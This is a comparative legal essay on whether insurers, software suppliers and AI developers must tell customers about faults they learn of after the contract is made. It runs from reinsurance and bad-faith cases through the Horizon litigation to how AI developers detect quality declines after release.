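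The court's economic reasoning applies beyond this contract. A reinsurer normally has no contact with the original policyholder and does not investigate claims. If it had to repeat the ceding insurer's work, it would have to charge so much that nobody would buy reinsurance. The court said that judges should adopt "information-forcing default rules" for the trade. Such rules apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and they require the party that already has the facts to share them or negotiate a different arrangement.

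North River replied that its parent's letters had told Unigard enough to investigate for itself. Mansfield might have had some sympathy with this argument, since he excused silence about matters the other side could have discovered. The Second Circuit rejected the argument because the letters did not mention this type of reinsurance, and the party that can give notice most cheaply must do so. On that reasoning, scattered clues do not replace a clear warning, even when the recipient is a professional insurer.

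### Why the reinsurer still had to pay

Unigard nevertheless lost its main argument. The Second Circuit had asked New York's highest court whether a reinsurer must show that late notice harmed it. The New York court said yes, and the Second Circuit took this to mean financial harm, so losing the right to take part in the defence was not enough by itself. Unigard would have had to show, for example, that its lawyers could have defeated a claim or settled it for less.

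The requirement was demanding because the two companies' interests differed. North River could pass on to its reinsurers everything it paid victims, but it had to bear its own administrative costs. It therefore had a reason to join a scheme that reduced those costs, even if its reinsurers would have preferred to examine each claim. But the scheme's formulas might have lowered some payments while raising others, and Unigard had not shown that it was worse off overall.

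Unigard could also have won by showing that the ceding insurer acted in bad faith, since an earlier case suggested that a reinsurer would then not need to prove harm. The court decided that bad faith required at least gross negligence or recklessness. Ordinary carelessness was not enough, because almost every failure to report something important involves some carelessness, so counting it would remove the requirement to prove harm. Deliberate deception would qualify, and so would a failure to set up "routine practices and controls" for notifying reinsurers, because a company without them has wilfully disregarded the risk that its reinsurers will not be told.

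For example, two insurers each forget to report a large factory fire to their reinsurers. One requires its claims staff to check every loss above $1 million against a list of reinsurers, but a clerk misses the file. The other has no procedure for reporting losses. The first insurer loses its reinsurance only if the delay cost the reinsurer money, while the second can lose it without proof of harm.

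North River resembled the first insurer. Crum & Forster had a unit for asbestos claims and had calculated its exposure. It had left reporting to the business divisions, which had a reason to notify the reinsurers because they would collect from them. The court found no intention to deceive. Nobody explained why the telex had left out contracts like Unigard's, but the court thought the omission was at worst simple negligence. Unigard therefore had to pay its share, although it won a separate argument that it did not owe legal expenses above the limit of its contract.

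The good-faith ruling mattered less to the result than it may appear, because the notice clause already required the same warning. But in deciding the breach, the court judged the company partly by whether it had a working system for passing on bad news, not just by what an individual knew on a particular day, which is unusual among the cases on continuing duties.

### What an insurer must do for its own policyholder

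Much of the law on ordinary policies comes from California, where it grew out of liability insurance. The insurer usually decides whether to settle a claim against its policyholder, and their interests can conflict. Suppose a policy pays up to $100,000, and an injured person who will probably win $500,000 at trial offers to settle for $90,000. If the insurer refuses, it risks only another $10,000, while the policyholder risks $400,000.

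In *Comunale v Traders & General* (1958), an insurer refused to defend a driver who had hit two pedestrians, and turned down their offer to settle for $4,000. The jury awarded more than the policy covered, and the Supreme Court of California made the insurer liable for the entire amount. In *Crisci v Security* (1967), a landlady was sued after her tenant fell through a staircase. Her insurer rejected a settlement within the policy's $10,000 limit, and a jury then awarded $101,000. She lost her property and her health. The court made the insurer pay the excess and $25,000 for her mental suffering.

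The court then extended the principle to claims by policyholders for their own losses. In *Gruenberg v Aetna* (1973) it revived a restaurant owner's case against insurers that had refused to pay after a fire. In *Egan v Mutual of Omaha* (1979) it upheld compensation for a disabled roofer whose insurer had not investigated his claim properly, but overturned a $5 million punitive award as excessive. Insurers had to give their policyholders' interests at least as much consideration as their own. If they unreasonably failed to, they committed a tort, a civil wrong for which courts can award damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages.

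The duty binds policyholders too, but the consequences differ. The Supreme Court of California's *Kransco v. American Empire Surplus Lines Insurance Company* (2000) involved Kransco, which made the Slip 'N Slide, a backyard water toy. A man who had broken his neck on one offered to settle for $750,000 during his trial. Kransco agreed, but its main insurer would contribute only $250,000, and the jury awarded about $12.3 million. Kransco sued the insurer, which blamed Kransco for giving false pretrial answers about earlier injuries. The jury in that case put 90 per cent of the fault on Kransco.

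The court refused to reduce the damages, partly because the insurer had known about the false answers when it rejected the offer. More generally, a policyholder pays the premium at the start and then depends on the insurer to perform if disaster comes. Because of this imbalance, the insurer's breach is a tort, while the policyholder's is only a breach of contract, and the court would not offset one against the other. Policyholders who commit fraud can still be sued in tort.

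### Telling a policyholder about her rights

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Sarchett v. Blue Shield of California* (1987) comes closest to a duty of candour. In 1976 John Sarchett spent three days in hospital because his doctor feared leukaemia or a bleeding ulcer. Blue Shield refused to pay the $1,203.05 bill, saying the stay was not medically necessary. The policy entitled Sarchett to an impartial review and then arbitration, but Blue Shield repeatedly refused his claim without telling him this. After six months of protests, it mentioned a review only to the hospital's own committee, and demanded better information first, although the policy set no such condition.

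The court relied on its decision in *Davis v Blue Cross* (1979), which required insurers to bring useful information to a policyholder's attention when he could lose his rights by not knowing it. Once an insurer realises that a policyholder disputes its decision, it must take active steps to tell him what the policy allows him to do, unless he clearly knows already. Six of the seven judges agreed that Blue Shield had broken this duty, even though the policy set out the procedure under a bold heading.

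However, the Supreme Court also held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that Blue Shield could not question the doctor's decision. It cancelled Sarchett's award of about $100,000 and ordered a new trial, at which the jury would hear that Blue Shield had acted in bad faith by keeping quiet about the review. It was unclear whether that silence had caused any separate loss.

Justice Lucas dissented on the duty to speak. Sarchett had the booklet and had looked at it before he chose the plan. Lucas asked whether insurers would next have to remind a patient to send in his bills, and objected to making them "a paternalistic overseer". The majority replied that a court can hold someone to a clause he never read and still require the insurer to mention it when his letters show that he does not know about it. This is persuasive because the insurer is already writing to him about the same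 claim and can add a sentence with almost no effort. A duty to search every file for people who might have missed a benefit would be harder to justify.

The duty begins before a payment falls due. In the California Court of Appeal's *Schwartz v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (2001), an uninsured driver hit a limousine carrying two couples, the Schwartzes and the Weinsteins. State Farm had provided $2 million of extra cover for the four to share, available once their main insurance had paid out. The Weinsteins reached that point first, and State Farm paid them $1,528,040 while knowing that the Schwartzes also had a claim, which left the Schwartzes only $471,960. The Schwartzes' lawyer said he learned of the Weinsteins' award only after State Farm had paid it.

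State Farm argued that it had owed the Schwartzes nothing at the time. The court held that the insurer's duty of good faith had existed since the contract began, and sent the case back for trial. State Farm could have tried to negotiate a fair division or asked a court to divide the money. Without a duty of good faith, the two couples would have had to compete to claim the money first, and neither would have had a right to hear from the insurer about the other's claim.

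### Limits of the American duty

In each of these cases, the policyholder stood to lose something the contract provided. The insurer had to settle a claim, pay a loss, explain a right of review or share a fund fairly. The covenant does not require an insurer to pass on all news that a policyholder might find useful. California courts usually hold that an insurer cannot break the covenant if the policy could never have covered the claim.

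States disagree about the consequences of an insurer's bad faith. Oklahoma followed *Comunale* and *Crisci* in treating a bad-faith refusal to settle as a tort. Utah's Supreme Court decided in 1985 that a policyholder whose own claim is mishandled can normally sue only for breach of contract. New York does not recognise a separate tort for an insurer's bad-faith refusal to pay its own policyholder, but since 2008 its highest court has allowed damages beyond the policy limit if the parties could have foreseen the loss when they made the contract.

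California has refused to extend the tort to most other contracts. In *Foley v Interactive Data* (1988), an employee said his employer dismissed him after he reported that his new supervisor was under investigation for embezzlement. The court limited him to contract damages on his good-faith claim because the relationship between employee and employer was not enough like that between policyholder and insurer. *Freeman & Mills v Belcher Oil* (1995), a dispute over an accounting firm's fees, overruled an earlier decision that had allowed a tort claim against a business for denying in bad faith that a contract existed. A Californian company that buys software is still protected by the implied covenant, but it normally cannot recover the extra damages that Crisci received.

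### Why the two countries diverged

American courts go further partly because of who invoked the duty and why. In the main English cases, insurers relied on the continuing duty to avoid paying claims, and judges kept it narrow because the remedy could void the whole policy. In the Californian cases, policyholders wanted money for losses their insurers had caused, and a wider duty helped the party the judges thought vulnerable.

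This explanation is incomplete, because Unigard was also trying to avoid paying, as the English insurers were, yet the Second Circuit recognised a broad duty to give notice. It could do so safely because a breach by North River did not automatically release Unigard from the contract. English judges protected policyholders by narrowing the duty, whereas the American judges in *Unigard* limited the consequences of breaking it. *Catlin* fits the same pattern, because American marine law kept the severe remedy and has developed little duty after the contract is made.

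Who brought the claim also doesn't explain *Banque Keyser Ullmann*, where Swiss banks sued because an insurer had kept quiet about a broker's deception. Like Crisci, they wanted money, but they recovered nothing. General contract law is probably the more important difference. In the United States, a breach of the implied covenant is a breach of contract, so a court can award damages that match the loss. English law has no such general covenant, and a judge who found a breach of utmost good faith had few options between doing nothing and cancelling the policy. Lord Hobhouse called cancellation for later misconduct "effectively penal" (quoted in Lamart, *Certainty vs. Equity*, 2018).

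American judges have also been more open than British judges about relying on social policy. In *Kransco*, the Supreme Court of California justified the special tort for insurers' bad faith on the grounds that a policyholder buys protection against calamity and bargains from a weaker position. Britain has protected policyholders mainly through statute and regulation.

### The same silence in Leeds and Los Angeles

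Suppose two bakers, one in Leeds and one in Los Angeles, have identical fire policies. Each has a fire that causes 60,000 of damage, in pounds or dollars, and the insurer offers 40,000. The policy lets the baker ask for an independent valuation within sixty days, after which the insurer's figure is final. Both bakers write twice to say the offer is too low, and neither seems to know they can ask for a valuation. The insurer doesn't tell them, and the sixty days pass.

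The Los Angeles baker has a strong case. Her insurer knew that she disputed the figure and had reason to think she did not know her rights, and the same two facts made Blue Shield's silence a breach. If she can show that an independent valuer would have agreed with her, she can claim the missing 20,000 and perhaps further losses, such as income from weeks when she could not afford to reopen.

The Leeds baker would struggle to recover the money under the duty of utmost good faith, because English courts have not recognised a general duty to keep a policyholder informed and have refused damages for non-disclosure. Her lawyer could argue, along the lines that Soyer and Tettenborn suggest, that the insurer should not be able to rely on the deadline. A complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service might be a better choice, since the regulator requires insurers to give reasonable guidance on claims.

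If there had been no fire, but the insurer had noticed from other customers' claims that the model of oven in both bakeries tends to overheat and had told nobody, the Leeds baker would have no obvious claim, and the Los Angeles baker would probably have none either. Her policy would still cover a fire, so the insurer would not have deprived her of any benefit. Knowing about the oven would help her prevent a fire, but *Sarchett* concerns only her rights under the policy, and *Unigard* requires disclosure only of losses that may fall on a reinsurer. Yet this case is the most similar to a known failure in an AI product, because the company learned of the problem from many customers and each customer could not easily discover it alone.

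### Australia's statutory duty

In Australia, legislation imposes a duty that continues after the contract is made. Section 13 of the Insurance Contracts Act 1984 adds a term to the contract requiring each party to act towards the other with the utmost good faith in any matter arising under or in relation to it. Because the duty is a term of the contract, a policyholder can claim damages if the insurer breaches it. The High Court of Australia held in 2007 that an insurer can breach the duty without being dishonest. Since March 2019 the regulator has also been able to ask a court to impose civil penalties on an insurer that breaches the duty.

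The Act does not cover reinsurance or most marine insurance. Marine policies remain under a 1909 statute that copied the original English wording, including the right to avoid the contract. Lamart, a shipping lawyer in Sydney, argues that this arrangement now favours insurers too heavily and Australia should reform it to match its general insurance law and the changes abroad.

The Federal Court applied section 13 to an insurer's silence in *ASIC v TAL Life (No 2)* (2021), a case brought by the financial regulator. A woman with cervical cancer had claimed on a policy that replaced her income if she could not work. TAL began examining her medical history without telling her that it was checking whether she had answered its original questions truthfully. It found a history of depression that she had not mentioned and cancelled the policy. The court held that TAL should have told her about the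 investigation and given her a chance to respond before it acted. The events happened before 2019, so the new penalties did not apply.

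## Can ordinary contract law require a supplier to disclose a known software fault?

Ordinary contract law can require a supplier to disclose a known software fault, but seldom does. In the English case closest to the AI question, *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser held that the Post Office's contracts with the people who ran its branches contained an unwritten term about disclosing known bugs in its accounting software. He derived the term from a duty of good faith that English courts read into a small class of long-term contracts. Other judges have since made it harder for a contract to qualify.

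### What happened with Horizon

The Post Office belongs to the British state and has more than 11,000 branches. Subpostmasters, usually self-employed shopkeepers, run most of them under contract. Around 2000 the Post Office required them all to start using Horizon, a computer system that recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

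Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording £8,000 in cash that she had moved to another branch. The screen froze, she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, so her accounts appeared to be £24,000 short.

Under the older contract, a subpostmaster had to make good only losses caused by his own "negligence, carelessness or error" or by his assistants. Fraser held that the Post Office had to prove such fault, but it had demanded payment as if subpostmasters were liable for every shortfall. They could seldom show that they were not liable, because they could not see the data that passed between the Post Office and the companies whose products they sold, such as the operator of the National Lottery. Some paid from their savings and some went bankrupt. The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions,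 and courts convicted subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting and sent some to prison.

In his second main judgment, in December 2019, Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser 2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the bugs with their dates. One bug, which mostly struck between August and October 2010, made a branch's accounts seem to balance when they did not. Notes of a meeting that year show that Post Office and Fujitsu staff worried that, if the bug became widely known, branches might lose confidence in Horizon and those already disputing its figures in court might use the bug as evidence. Meanwhile, according to the claimants, the Post Office was telling complaining subpostmasters that nobody else had the problem.

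In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the prosecutions had been an abuse of the court's process. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

### The term about known bugs

The 2019 judgment on the contracts concerned about 550 claimants, who proposed 21 implied terms. An English court normally implies a term only if the contract would not work without it or the term is too obvious to need stating. The Post Office proposed two modest terms of its own, which the claimants accepted: neither side would prevent the other from performing the contract, and each would give the cooperation the other needed to perform it. The Post Office argued that, given these two terms, the court should imply none of the 21.

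Fraser disagreed and held that the contracts carried a duty of good faith, which forbids conduct that reasonable and honest people would find commercially unacceptable, even if it is not dishonest. Seventeen of the 21 proposed terms followed from that duty. One required the Post Office to "communicate, alternatively, not to conceal known problems, bugs or errors" that might cost subpostmasters money. Another covered the extent to which other subpostmasters were having the same trouble. A third barred the Post Office from hiding its ability to alter branch data remotely.

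The word "alternatively" matters because a duty to communicate a bug requires more than a duty not to conceal it. Suppose the Post Office discovers that a bug has caused errors in the accounts of sixty branches. If it has a duty to communicate the bug, it must write to all sixty. If it has only a duty not to conceal the bug, it can perhaps wait until one of them asks, or until it is about to demand money that it knows may not be owed. Fraser accepted the term as the claimants had drafted it and did not choose between the two versions. He did not need to, since he was not yet deciding whether the Post Office had broken any of its duties. The parties settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, before any trial on that question, so the court never decided how much a supplier must volunteer under such a term or what it must pay for staying silent.

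The term about known bugs also has a narrower legal basis than most of the others that would help a software customer, because it depends on the finding that these were relational contracts. Fraser based some terms on necessity, including the duties to provide a system reasonably fit for purpose and to take reasonable care over matters affecting the accounts. He observed that a party acting in good faith might still provide inadequate training, so a duty to do the job properly could not come from good faith. In case a higher court disagreed with him about good faith, he also named several of the seventeen terms that he would have implied anyway, such as keeping accurate records and investigating a shortfall fairly before demanding payment, but he did not include the term about known bugs.

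### Which contracts are relational

In English law, a relational contract is a long-term contract that depends on trust and cooperation. Leggatt (2013) introduced the idea to English case law in *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited*, a dispute over an agreement for a Singapore company to distribute Manchester United fragrances in parts of Asia. He thought that some contracts, such as franchises and long-term distribution agreements, rely on a degree of communication and loyalty that the written terms do not spell out. He suggested that deliberately withholding information the other side needs to perform such a contract might amount to bad faith. The supplier in that case had gone further and given its distributor false information.

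In *Bates*, Fraser listed nine features. The first, that no express term rules out a duty of good faith, is a condition. The others are indications, and a contract need not have them all. The parties intend a long relationship and mean to perform with integrity. They are committed to collaborating, and may be unable to put all their aims in writing. They trust each other, though not as a beneficiary trusts a trustee, and they communicate a great deal. One or both may have invested heavily, and the relationship may be exclusive.

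The subpostmasters' contracts had all nine features. Many subpostmasters had spent more on their branch than they had ever spent on anything else, and the Post Office had examined their business plans before appointing them. The Post Office could end the contract on three or six months' notice, but this did not change the conclusion, because both sides had still expected the appointment to last. Fraser gave no weight to the imbalance of power, although he called the Post Office's position extraordinarily powerful. He thought that relying on the imbalance would mean rewriting an unfair bargain, whereas the court's task was to identify what kind of bargain the parties had made.

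### The courts since Bates

Later judges have mostly accepted the duty of good faith but been wary of Fraser's list of features. Six months after *Bates*, in a dispute over control of Sheffield United football club, Mr Justice Fancourt said it was better to start with the ordinary question of whether good faith was obviously intended or necessary. In *Candey v Bosheh* (2022), the Court of Appeal rejected a law firm's claim that its client owed it a duty of good faith under a fee agreement. Lord Justice Coulson wrote of an "avalanche" of such claims, few of which had succeeded, and treated Fraser's list as a "sense check". Yet in November 2019 he had refused the Post Office permission to appeal against Fraser's judgment. Butler (2026) reports in *Good Faith; Bad Law?* that Professor Paul Davies and Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge writing in a law journal, called the decision in *Bates* "unconvincing".

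The claimants did win in *Ellis v John Benson* (2025). Twenty driving instructors said the managing director of the school that franchised them had bullied and insulted them. Mr Justice Freedman declined to imply a duty of good faith into every franchise contract, but he implied one into these contracts on their facts and found that the school had broken it. Unlike Fraser, he gave considerable weight to the instructors' weaker bargaining position. Butler, who represented the school, says it has the Court of Appeal's permission to appeal.

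A year later the High Court went the other way in *Svella Connect v Virgin Media*, decided on 26 August 2026. Svella installed fibre-optic cable for Virgin Media. In July 2024 the two companies settled a dispute on terms that included the prospect of more work. That November Virgin Media's only customer for the network cut its plans, leaving fewer than a third of the expected installations. Svella's claims included a breach of good faith, which Mr Justice Pepperall dismissed without a trial. According to *Another blow to the "relational contract"* (2026), by 4 Pump Court, the chambers whose barristers acted for Virgin Media, he held that a court can imply a duty of good faith only where it is necessary, and that a contract does not acquire one merely by being relational. The claimant has to identify a gap in the contract that the term would fill. Peters & Peters' *Mind the gap* (2026) likewise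 takes the case to mean that a court cannot imply a term on a point the contract already covers.

This makes it harder for a court to imply the known-bugs term again. A judge following *Svella* would ask whether a software contract could work without a duty to report bugs, and most could, though badly. *Beyond Relational Contracts* (Younesi, 2026) argues instead that good faith should be implied into all commercial agreements. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Ellis* could shift the law either way, but the case concerns insults and intimidation, so it may have little bearing on whether a supplier can stay silent about a fault.

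### Would an AI subscription qualify?

A court would almost certainly not imply a duty of good faith into the usual subscription to an AI model. The customer accepts standard terms online, pays by the month or according to use, and can leave whenever it likes. It may never speak to anyone at the developer and may use two rival models at once. In *Acer v Mansion* (2014), a dispute between a distributor of financial products and a firm of advisers, the judge refused to imply good faith partly because either side could leave at fairly short notice and neither had to spend much in reliance on the relationship continuing. A developer usually also reserves the right to change or withdraw its models. JD Supra's *More than a leap of good faith to override express terms* describes *Mackie v RCI*, in which a lender's contracts left it free to decide whether to lend at all. The court held that there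 was "no room" for an implied duty of good faith that would contradict that freedom.

Some customers could make a better case. Suppose a hospital group signs a seven-year agreement under which a developer adapts a model to its records, places engineers in its offices and becomes its only supplier. The group spends £20 million rebuilding its systems around the model. Its position is much closer to that of the subpostmasters. A long, detailed contract can still be relational, as the Court of Appeal has said that a 25-year highways contract of 5,190 pages could be. But lawyers negotiating a deal of that size would probably include a clause on reporting faults. If the clause covered only outages, a court applying *Svella* might conclude that the parties had dealt with the subject and chosen to leave out falls in quality. So a customer will seldom have both a relational contract and no clause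 on reporting faults.

An English customer may do better relying on section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, which requires a business that supplies a service to use reasonable care and skill. The subpostmasters could not rely on it because Fraser decided that they were supplying a service to the Post Office, not the other way round. An AI developer plainly does supply a service, so its customer could argue that a careful supplier would tell users if it knew its summaries were leaving things out. The developer would point to the exclusions in its terms, and the court would have to decide whether those were reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. In *Bates* the court found unreasonable a clause in the Post Office's newer contract that made subpostmasters liable for losses that were not their fault. Judges are less willing to help a large corporate customer that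 could have negotiated its terms.

### Canada's rule against misleading the other side

Canadian law takes a position between the English and the insurance rules. In *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), a company that sold education savings plans misled one of its dealers about its plans for his business before declining to renew his contract. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised a duty of honest performance in every contract. Fasken's *Supreme Court of Canada Expands Duty of Honest Performance* (2021) explains that the parties must not lie or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performance. The duty applies even if the parties are not in a close relationship, and they cannot contract out of it altogether. But the court said it was not a duty of disclosure.

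The Supreme Court of Canada considered the difference between lying and keeping quiet in *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020). Callow cleared snow for condominium buildings in Ottawa under a two-year contract, which the owners' corporations could end on ten days' notice. Early in 2013 the corporations decided to end it before the second winter, but did not tell him. Over the summer their representatives talked to him as though a renewal was likely, and he did extra landscaping for free to improve his chances. The corporations gave notice in September, when it was too late for him to bid for other winter work.

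The Ontario Court of Appeal ruled against Callow because the corporations had no duty to disclose their decision. The Supreme Court agreed that a party may end a contract without early warning, but it restored the trial judge's award of about C$80,000. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada rules on the scope of the duty* (2020), a party breaks the duty of honest performance if it knows its own misleading conduct has caused a false belief and deliberately stays silent instead of correcting it. Justice Côté dissented because she thought the corporations had only kept quiet.

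Under the Canadian rule, whether the company must disclose the fault in its summaries depends on what it has already said. If it announced that the February update improved accuracy, then learned in March that the update had reduced it and said nothing, it would be leaving customers with a false belief that it had created. Customers would then have a fair argument, although the company believed its announcement at the time, whereas *Callow* concerned people who knowingly misled the contractor from the start. If the company installed the update without comment, customers would probably have no claim. Mondaq's *An important clarification of the duty of honest contractual performance* notes that the duty does not seem to extend to telling the other side about unsatisfactory performance. This rule gives a cautious company a reason to say as little as possible about its updates.

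### American contract law outside insurance

The American implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing applies to software contracts as well as to insurance. Jones Day's *Towards an Implied Duty of Good Faith Under English Law* (2013) quotes a similar rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that states have adopted for sales of goods. But American software customers cannot claim the extra damages available to policyholders, as California's courts decided when they confined the bad-faith tort to insurance. They also have trouble establishing a breach.

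The covenant protects benefits that the contract already gives. In *Guz v Bechtel* (2000), a case brought by an employee who had lost his job, the Supreme Court of California held that the covenant cannot impose duties beyond the terms of the agreement. Under the Code's official commentary, the good-faith rule likewise does not create a separate claim, so a customer must connect the bad faith to a specific duty under the contract.

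Suppose a contract gives customers a refund for any fault they report within thirty days. A supplier that finds a fault, disguises it and waits for the thirty days to pass has probably broken the covenant, for much the same reason that Blue Shield did when it failed to tell Sarchett of his right to a review. If the contract offers no refund and promises nothing about quality, the supplier's silence does not deprive the customer of anything the contract promised, and a court would probably not add a duty to report faults.

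### Consumer law and the date of sale

Consumer-protection statutes come closer to requiring disclosure. Californian courts, for example, can treat silence about a defect as deceptive if the seller had a duty to speak. In *LiMandri v Judkins* (1997) a state appeal court said such a duty can arise when one party has exclusive knowledge of important facts, actively conceals them or tells only part of the truth. Exclusive knowledge is very close to the situation Mansfield described in *Carter v Boehm*.

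But the claim depends on whether the silence led the customer to buy, so the seller must have known of the defect at the time of sale. In *Wilson v Hewlett-Packard* (2012), laptop owners complained that a weak connection stopped their machines from taking power. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not plausibly alleged that the company knew of the defect when it sold them the laptops. Californian judges have also disagreed about whether the defect must endanger safety or whether it is enough that it defeats the product's central function.

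Timing would defeat many claims about AI models. A customer who bought a year's access in January cannot say that the company's silence in March persuaded it to buy, although a customer who signed up in April can. A customer who pays monthly could argue that each payment after March was a new purchase, just as an English policyholder must make fresh disclosure at each renewal. This argument has some merit, but California's main consumer statute would not help a business that uses the model to summarise its documents, because it covers only people who buy for personal, family or household purposes.

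### Apple's slower iPhones

In January 2017 Apple released an update that slowed some iPhones with ageing batteries to stop them from shutting down without warning. It did not tell owners about the slowing. That December the founder of a benchmarking company published speed tests that showed it, and Apple confirmed it. Apple apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. For almost a year, owners who thought their phones were wearing out could have bought new ones when a new battery would have been enough.

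Many iPhone owners had bought their phones before the update existed, so it was hard for them to claim that Apple had hidden the problem at the time of sale. Their lawyers also relied on laws against computer intrusion, arguing that Apple had damaged the phones without permission because owners who agreed to install an update had not agreed to a slower phone. A federal judge in California let those claims go forward. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay owners between $310 million and $500 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and it paid another $113 million to settle with more than thirty states. In France the consumer-protection authority obtained a €25 million fine because Apple had not told owners that the updates could slow their phones.

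Apple therefore paid heavily for its silence, but no court decided that it had a contractual duty to speak. The intrusion argument would also be of little use to most AI customers. The iPhone owners could argue that Apple had interfered with their own devices, but a company that updates a hosted AI model changes software on its own servers, not on its customers' computers.

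## What do AI developers learn after release that their customers cannot see?

After releasing an AI product, a developer can compare results across all its customers, and it knows when it has changed the model or the computers that run it. It can therefore identify failures that no single customer could. But customers often notice problems first, and developers have sometimes taken weeks to find the cause.

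### How a developer finds out

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tested model updates at the time before releasing them to everyone. Staff ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions that scored a new version on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced employees talked to the model to judge whether its behaviour felt right, and separate safety tests covered topics such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and how they used it.

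Once everyone has the update, the developer can see from the totals a decline that a single customer could miss. Suppose the users of a summarising tool produce a million summaries a week and normally mark 2 per cent of them as bad. After the update they mark 2.6 per cent. The weekly total rises from 20,000 to 26,000, whereas chance alone would usually move it by only about 140. A customer that produces 200 summaries a week marks about five as bad instead of four, which could easily be chance.

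Totals show that something has changed but seldom why, so engineers also need examples of bad answers, which many products let users report with a button or command. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced three problems in its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* credits the fixes to users who had sent feedback or posted examples online that engineers could reproduce.

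Outsiders also find failures. Security companies test the code that models write, and independent researchers look for ways to attack AI products. Researchers who find a weakness usually report it privately and give the developer time to fix it before publishing, so the developer knows about it while most customers do not.

### What one customer can see

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer today and a poor one tomorrow. A customer who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell whether the product has become worse. Faults can also affect some customers more than others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none, and customers'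 reports seemed to contradict each other.

The product can also change without notice. OpenAI did not announce the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Some developers let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model, but this does not protect them from faults in the servers that run it. Public status pages give only rough information. In its notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all models, subscription tiers and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

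Customers see even less when the product works alone for long periods. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats information asymmetry as one of the main problems with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A customer who gives an agent a day's work may check the result but not see most of the decisions that led to it.

A determined customer can learn more by running the same tests every week. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code that spring. But the firm could not tell which of Anthropic's changes was responsible, and its chief executive, Dave Kennedy, worried that novice programmers would not notice the flaws.

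### An experiment with hidden quality

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people cope when they cannot tell good AI systems from bad ones, which it called lemons after Akerlof's term for bad cars. Online, 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether photographs showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each round they could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and each correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent.

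The researchers included three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw each system's accuracy score from earlier testing, which was only partial disclosure because a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. A smaller group, facing nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed every lemon. The researchers replaced the systems after each round so that nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

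With six lemons, people should have worked alone if they had no scores and used a system if they had them. A system picked at random would be right 45 per cent of the time, while the researchers expected people working alone to be right 55 per cent of the time. Ruling out the low scorers left four good systems and two lemons, and a random pick from those six would be right 65 per cent of the time.

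Participants learned after every round whether their answer was correct, but without the scores, their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved. They overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Seeing the scores did not change how often people used the AI systems, but it made them choose fewer lemons. With the scores, they earned about 36 more coins per ten rounds when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six, or roughly one extra correct answer. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

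Full disclosure was worth about 91 coins per ten rounds, or three more correct answers. But participants who could identify a system that was right 90 per cent of the time used the AI for only 58 per cent of their decisions.

Real customers usually stay with one product and can learn from experience with it, which the experiment prevented. But it is much harder to notice that a product leaves details out of some summaries than that it is wrong 85 per cent of the time, and few customers learn immediately whether each answer was right. The experiment also tested information that people see when choosing a product, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings on a product they already use.

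### What customers know better

A developer may know how often its model leaves details out of summaries, but the customer knows whether those details matter. A missing date may be harmless in a summary of a news article but cause a law firm to lose a case. The developer usually doesn't see the decision a customer made using the summary or the loss that resulted.

Developers often do not see the text that customers exchange with their models. Business contracts may forbid a developer to keep or read customers' data, and a developer that publishes its model for others to run on their own computers may receive no data at all. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack information from customers about how much those customers use the models and for what.

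Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its 2025 investigation into faults affecting its models' answers. The rules limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not look at many of the answers they needed to find the faults. A developer may therefore know about a failure without knowing which customers it harmed, and a duty to disclose known failures would have to allow for this.

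### Service faults

Failures that stop the service working are the easiest to disclose, but a customer who gets an error message already knows that something is wrong. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records errors lasting 4 hours and 24 minutes and an OpenAI notice from the minute the record begins. The site opens an incident when it detects trouble or when OpenAI announces it, so the errors may have begun earlier. A month before, OpenAI had posted a notice of degraded performance in its 6.1 Sol model while it was still investigating what it called "a potential issue", so developers can evidently warn customers before they understand a problem.

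Faults that leave the service running are harder to notice. On 5 August 2025 Anthropic began misrouting about 0.8 per cent of requests to its Sonnet 4 model, sending ordinary requests to servers configured for very long documents. On 29 August a routine change in how it shared work among its servers increased the errors, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

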